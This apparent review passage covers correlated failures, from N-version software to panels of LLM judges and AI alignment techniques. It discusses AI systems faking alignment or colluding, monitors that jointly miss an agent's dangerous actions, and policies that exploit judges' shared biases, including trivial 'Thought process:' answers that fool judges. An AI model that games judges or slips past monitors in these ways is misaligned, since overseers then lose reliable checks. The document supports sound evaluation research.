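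In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. They also argued that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. In their view, the critics' 64-page specification fixed so much of the design that the programs had little room to differ.

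A NASA experiment is probably better evidence than either side's arguments. Its 20 programs came from a process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, those programs also did not fail independently. Another critic later co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic". Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for the one problem they had studied, and did not claim that voting was useless.

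### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this by supposing that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs written independently then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

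probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independent failures would give only the first term. Programs written independently therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose that 99% of inputs cause no failures and the remaining 1% each cause half of all programs to fail. Each program fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two programs fail together on 0.25% of inputs, which is a hundred times the 0.0025% expected if their failures were independent.

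Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a voting system would need to fail less than once in a billion times. In their example, a single program failed on about 2 in 10,000 inputs, and each of the hardest inputs caused 10% of programs to fail. The system needed 17 programs, but would have needed only 5 if the programs had failed independently. If more than half of all programs fail on an input, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it.

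The same reasoning could explain much of the correlation between LLM judges if some items are hard for language models in general but easy for people.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. The methods might use different programming languages or different ways of testing. If A and B are two methods, each with its own θ, then

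probability that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, much as wind and solar are weak in different seasons. Littlewood and Miller prove that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure, and that in theory this chance can be even lower than if the methods failed independently.

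It is difficult to do better than independence when most inputs are easy for both methods. Suppose again that only 1% of inputs are hard, and they fall into two equal groups. Method A's programs fail on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second, and method B's programs do the reverse. Each program still fails on 0.5% of all inputs.

| Pair of programs | Inputs on which both fail |
|---|---|
| Both written by method A | 0.41% |
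| One by method A, one by method B | 0.09% |
| Prediction for independent failures | 0.0025% |

Mixing the methods removes more than three-quarters of the simultaneous failures, but the pair still fails together 36 times as often as independent programs would. For the pair to match independent programs, each method could fail on only about one in 400 of the inputs in its easier group. A unit test and a judge that reads the code may come closer to this than two judges do, but some bad programs will probably pass both.

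For systems that take a majority vote of three, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods, except under conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

### Alignment techniques that fail under the same conditions

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask a similar question about AI safety methods. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

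They compare seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** and **AI feedback** train a model on ratings from people or from another model.
- **Weak-to-strong** training uses a weaker supervisor's labels to train a stronger model.
- In **debate**, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
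- **Scientist AI** is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In **iterated amplification**, a person divides hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and the results train a stronger system.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai see a real chance of the technique failing under that condition.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
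|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept high costs or weaker performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| AI learns early in training to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
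| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical columns, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. All three are among the cheapest techniques to use with current models, but combining them would add little protection against the conditions that threaten all three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Under every condition except the last, at least one of them holds up. The last condition threatens six of the seven techniques.

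Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and some of the entries in their table are debatable. For example, they suggest in the text that the AI systems working on different parts of a task in iterated amplification might deceive people or collude, but they mark the technique as safe from both in the table. They also call very high capability a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but mark that condition as unclear in the table.

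By Eckhardt and Lee's reasoning, if two techniques are both more likely to fail under the same condition, their failures will tend to be correlated. They may not always fail together, because each might fail only occasionally under that condition, and on different occasions.

### When the average is enough

Average accuracy is usually enough for ranking models. If a panel wrongly passes or fails 5% of a model's answers, the model's score is off by at most 5 points. Mistakes that raise or lower every model's score equally leave the ranking unchanged. Shared errors matter more when models have similar scores, or when every judge prefers one model's style.

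High average accuracy also helps a lot when the problem is random noise in preference data. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so random labeling mistakes partly cancel, although a bias the evaluators share, such as a preference for long answers, would not. A panel that further reduces random mistakes is useful even if all its evaluators are sometimes wrong at once.

Simultaneous failure matters most when one missed case can do serious harm. Suppose three monitors check an AI agent's actions, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. If half of each monitor's misses are actions that all three miss, at least one in 200 does, even though the average error rate is still 1%.

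A developer who uses a panel's scores as a training reward also has to consider simultaneous failure, even if they only want to improve average quality, because training can make rare shared errors common.

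## Whether shared errors can be measured in advance

Energy planners have decades of weather records and metered demand, but developers usually have nothing comparable. Before training, a developer can only estimate a panel's shared error from the panel's own scores, outside measures of quality, or assumptions about how judges go wrong.

### Why a panel's scores can't reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone are not enough. For any response, each judge's score is

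score = true quality + offset + error

The offset is whatever the judge adds to every response to that prompt. Now pick any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero for the prompt. Add h to the true quality of each response, and subtract it from every judge's error:

(true quality + h) + offset + (error − h) = the same score

Every score stays the same, and so does every statistic calculated from the scores, but the judges' shared error has changed by h.

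Suppose five judges all give a long answer 8 and a short answer 6. The long answer may be two points better, or the answers may be equally good and all five judges may be adding two points for length. Asking the same judges for more scores can't show which is true.

Disagreement, as Krogh and Vedelsby defined it, has the same blind spot, because a shared error moves the mean along with the scores. If J judges have independent individual errors of equal variance, the variance of the panel's error is the shared variance plus the individual variance divided by J, as before. If their offsets are also equal, then

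expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1)/J

The table applies these formulas to two panels of five judges. Every judge in both panels has a total error variance of 1.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Individual variance | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Variance of the panel's error | 0.92 | 0.28 |

Panel A looks far more reliable, with a ninth of the disagreement, but its error variance is more than three times as large.

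In both columns, the last two rows add up to 1, the error variance of a single judge. This is Krogh and Vedelsby's formula again, averaged over many responses. A developer who knew how accurate the individual judges were could therefore calculate the panel's error from how much the judges disagreed. But measuring even one judge's accuracy requires knowing the true quality of the responses.

Disagreement can also be a false alarm. If one judge is stricter than the others on a particular prompt, disagreement rises, but the same response still wins.

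### Disagreement as a guide to error

Early evidence on reward models was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained panels of reward models on human comparisons of summaries. All the models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the sample of comparisons they learned from.

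Gleave and Irving first tried having people label the comparisons on which the panel's members disagreed most. With a budget of 4,096 labels, this worked no better than choosing comparisons at random. That could have happened because all the comparisons were about equally informative, so they ran a second test in which a model trained on all the human data supplied the "true" preferences. This let them calculate each panel's error exactly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36 at best.

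Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. This would also explain why the result differs from that of Krogh and Vedelsby, whose small networks did learn better from the examples they disagreed about. They suggest pretraining several separate models, though this would give up some of the benefit of a single large one.

A small experiment by Afrin and Shihab leaves the question open. They trained one policy on preference data from the prompts with the most disagreement and another on data from random prompts. Over three pairs of training runs, a held-out judge scored the first policy 0.023 higher on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069.

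Disagreement is still useful for finding ambiguous prompts and individual mistakes. It just can't show that a panel is safe to train against.

### Outside measures of quality

Comparing the panel with an outside reference, such as a stronger judge, can overstate the panel's shared error because the reference makes mistakes too. If the reference overrates a response by two points, five judges who scored it correctly will all seem to have underrated it by two points. Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the reference looks exactly like error shared by the whole panel. The noise adds its variance to the panel's apparent error variance and leaves disagreement among the judges unchanged.

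Some of the reported correlation between judges may therefore come from faulty labels. Kohli checked one source of such faults, the 28 items across three datasets on which the top two human answers were tied. Switching those labels to the other tied answer changed the effective number of judges by at most 1.3%, though labels decided by a narrow majority could still matter.

A reference that shares the panel's errors is more dangerous because it hides them. If both give two extra points for length, the panel will seem to have no length bias.

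Two references can solve the problem of noise. Let z be the panel's error on a response, leaving out constant offsets, and let η₁ and η₂ be the errors of the two references. Measured against the references, the panel's error appears to be z − η₁ and z − η₂. Multiplying the two gives

(z − η₁)(z − η₂) = z² − zη₁ − zη₂ + η₁η₂

If the three errors average zero and are unrelated, the last three terms average zero over many responses, leaving the average of z², which is the variance of the panel's error. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, using one reference with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, while using two such references gave 0.623.

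The method depends on the references being unrelated to the panel and to each other. If half of the panel's error also appears in both references, the estimate is only a quarter of the true variance. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the references work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge.

Such pairs are hard to find for open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. They can't both be good measures of quality, and their scores alone don't show which one to drop.

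### A guarantee that needs 100,000 pairs

Afrin and Shihab also turned the two-reference method into a certificate, an upper limit on how much a panel can overrate the response it selects. The developer draws two responses to each prompt in a sample and subtracts one score from the other, which removes the offsets. The developer then uses the two references to estimate the panel's error variance, adds a safety margin for the limited sample, and puts the result into a version of the search bound that doesn't assume light tails.

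A test of this method on mathematics problems used the answer key as one reference and a reward model as the other. With 80 pairs of responses, the median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the safety margin was 0.61. The certificate was valid in all 855 combinations of panel, aggregation rule and number of candidates, but it was always uninformative because its upper limit was never tighter than the limit already set by the range of the scores.

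The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs. That may be practical when a program can check the answers, but hardly when people have to label them. The margin is calculated for the worst case that the scale allows, so a sharper calculation might require fewer pairs.

Estimating a correlation without a guarantee requires far fewer labelled items. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges stabilised after about 200 to 300.

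### Aggregation rules that allow for shared error

A developer without good references can still make assumptions about how judges err and build them into the aggregation rule. The classic method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, needs no labels. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate each judge's error rates. It then reweights the votes, updates the answers and repeats until the results settle.

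Dawid and Skene's method assumes that judges err independently once the true answer is fixed. If judges make the same mistakes, their agreement can therefore make them look accurate.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example in which this assumption reverses the answer. Three judges vote 0 or 1, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote alike, while judge 2 tends to differ from them. Judge 1 votes 0, and judges 2 and 3 vote 1.

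| True answer | Actual probability of these votes | Probability if the judges were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0048 | 0.0023 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0702 |

The calculation that treats the judges as independent gives answer 1 a probability of 97%, but the correct figure is 4%. Both calculations use the right error rates for each judge. The first is wrong because it doesn't account for the fact that judges 2 and 3 almost never both vote 1, and do so least often when 1 is the true answer.

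An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, avoids this by including a term for how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. Without using labels, Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted such models to the votes of six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
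| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same ties for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, ties that depend on the true answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These are large gains, although the comparison doesn't include the best single judge. The last model does best partly because agreement between judges can be informative. For example, if judges tend to agree about toxic comments and disagree about harmless ones, their agreement is evidence of toxicity.

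Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, analyse how judges' scores vary together across many responses and separate the common variation into several factors. One factor should be quality, and the others should be shared biases, such as a preference for longer responses. For numerical scores, CARE normally treats the strongest factor as quality.

CARE relies on that assumption to get around the identification limit. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary responses, which vary a lot in quality. It is less safe late in training, when a policy may write responses of similar quality that differ mainly in how well they exploit the judges. CARE could then treat the exploit as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is in doubt.

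### Do these rules beat a plain average?

Kohli tested several rules on the nine-judge panel, and the table shows the panel's accuracy under each. Kohli set the accuracy and portfolio weights using labelled data, then tested them on different items.

| Rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid and Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
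| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Portfolio weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Accuracy weighting and Dawid and Skene's method closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The best single judge still beat every rule for combining votes on three of the four datasets.

The portfolio weights did best of the four rules on three datasets and worst on AlphaNLI. When errors are highly correlated, a small mistake in measuring them can change such weights greatly. If two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are 73% and 27%. If the second standard deviation is 1.3 instead, the weights become 107% and −7%, so the rule subtracts some of the second judge's score. With uncorrelated errors, the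 same change would move the first judge's weight only from 55% to 63%.

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation goes further than the evidence, since Kohli didn't test Ising models or CARE. The effective number also describes a plain average, and a rule that uses differences between pairs of judges can sometimes do better.

Afrin and Shihab tested CARE in an audit of five reward models, three of them from the same family. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and each rule picked one. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32.

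| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen beforehand | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on measured covariance | 13 |

No rule clearly beat the plain mean, though three were ahead by one problem. But the five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average (interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overrated the chosen answers less.

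CARE's own tests look much better. Across six sets of numerical ratings, its error was 5% to 33% lower than that of a plain mean. The best-known figure, a 26.8% reduction, is relative to majority voting on one of these sets, where the reduction relative to the plain mean was only 9%. One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate rule on five of six classification and preference datasets. But the choice of version mattered. On one dataset, one version was right 70% of the time and the other only 54%, worse than a majority vote.

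Zhao and colleagues also tested worthless answers that fool judges, such as one containing only the words "Thought process:". A majority of the judges accepted six such answers 44% to 67% of the time. CARE never accepted two of them but accepted the other four 37% to 50% of the time.

The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differed. CARE's own tests used 11 to 20 judges, which makes shared patterns easier to detect than with five. Those judges were small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and a plain mean does badly if some judges are poor. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas Afrin and Shihab looked only at the top-scoring answer out of 32, where overrating does the most harm. The audit was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Compared with the plain mean, CARE's result could have been anywhere from 5 points worse to 3.3 points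 better.

None of these experiments trained a policy against CARE or an Ising model. Until someone does, the plain mean is a sensible default.

### What developers can measure now

The most practical way to measure shared error is to use tasks with known answers. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) took true factual claims and made some false by changing a number or a name. Three small AI judges from different companies then accepted or rejected each claim without looking anything up.

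The judges' misses had a correlation of 0.40 for changed numbers and 0.37 for changed names. For changed numbers, all three judges accepted the same false claim 3 times as often as independent judges would have. For changed names, they did so 18 times as often. Similar correlations can occur with very different ratios because the ratio also depends on how often each judge misses an error.

Zhou and Lin treat a panel as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the ratio is above 1.5 and chance is an unlikely explanation. The same judges then recheck every claim that a high-risk panel accepts, using a trusted source. With these sources, the three judges never all accepted the same false claim. On a control set of claims, the rule correctly did not call for a recheck in any of the ten trials. That avoided looking up sources for about 28% of the claims and raised the rate of false acceptances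 by only 0.4 percentage points.

A favourable result can go out of date. Zhou and Lin found that a panel classed as low-risk needs new labelled tests when the kind of claim changes. Training a policy continually changes its responses, as it did in Wang's experiments, so developers should repeat the measurement on responses from late in training. Because those responses don't exist beforehand, developers need either a trial run or regular checks during the real one.

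The later measurements should include the share of wrong answers that every judge accepts, because correlation can stay low even if the judges come to accept almost every wrong answer. If three judges each accept 99% of wrong answers independently, their errors have a correlation of zero, but 97% of wrong answers still get past all three.

It is uncertain how far these measurements apply to tasks without known answers. The effective number for Kohli's panel was similar on all four datasets, which gives some reason for confidence, but all four involved choosing between fixed options. Shared errors on mathematics are a reason not to use a panel for judging essays, but a panel with few shared errors on mathematics may still have a shared bias towards padded essays.

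Planted changes can partly fill this gap. A developer may not know how good an essay is, but knows that inserting a false statement made it worse, or that repeating a paragraph didn't make it better. If every judge gives the changed essay a higher score, the panel has a shared error. Soumik's comparisons of padded and formatted answers worked similarly. Such tests avoid the identification limit because the developer knows how quality changed, but they reveal only the errors that someone thought to test for.
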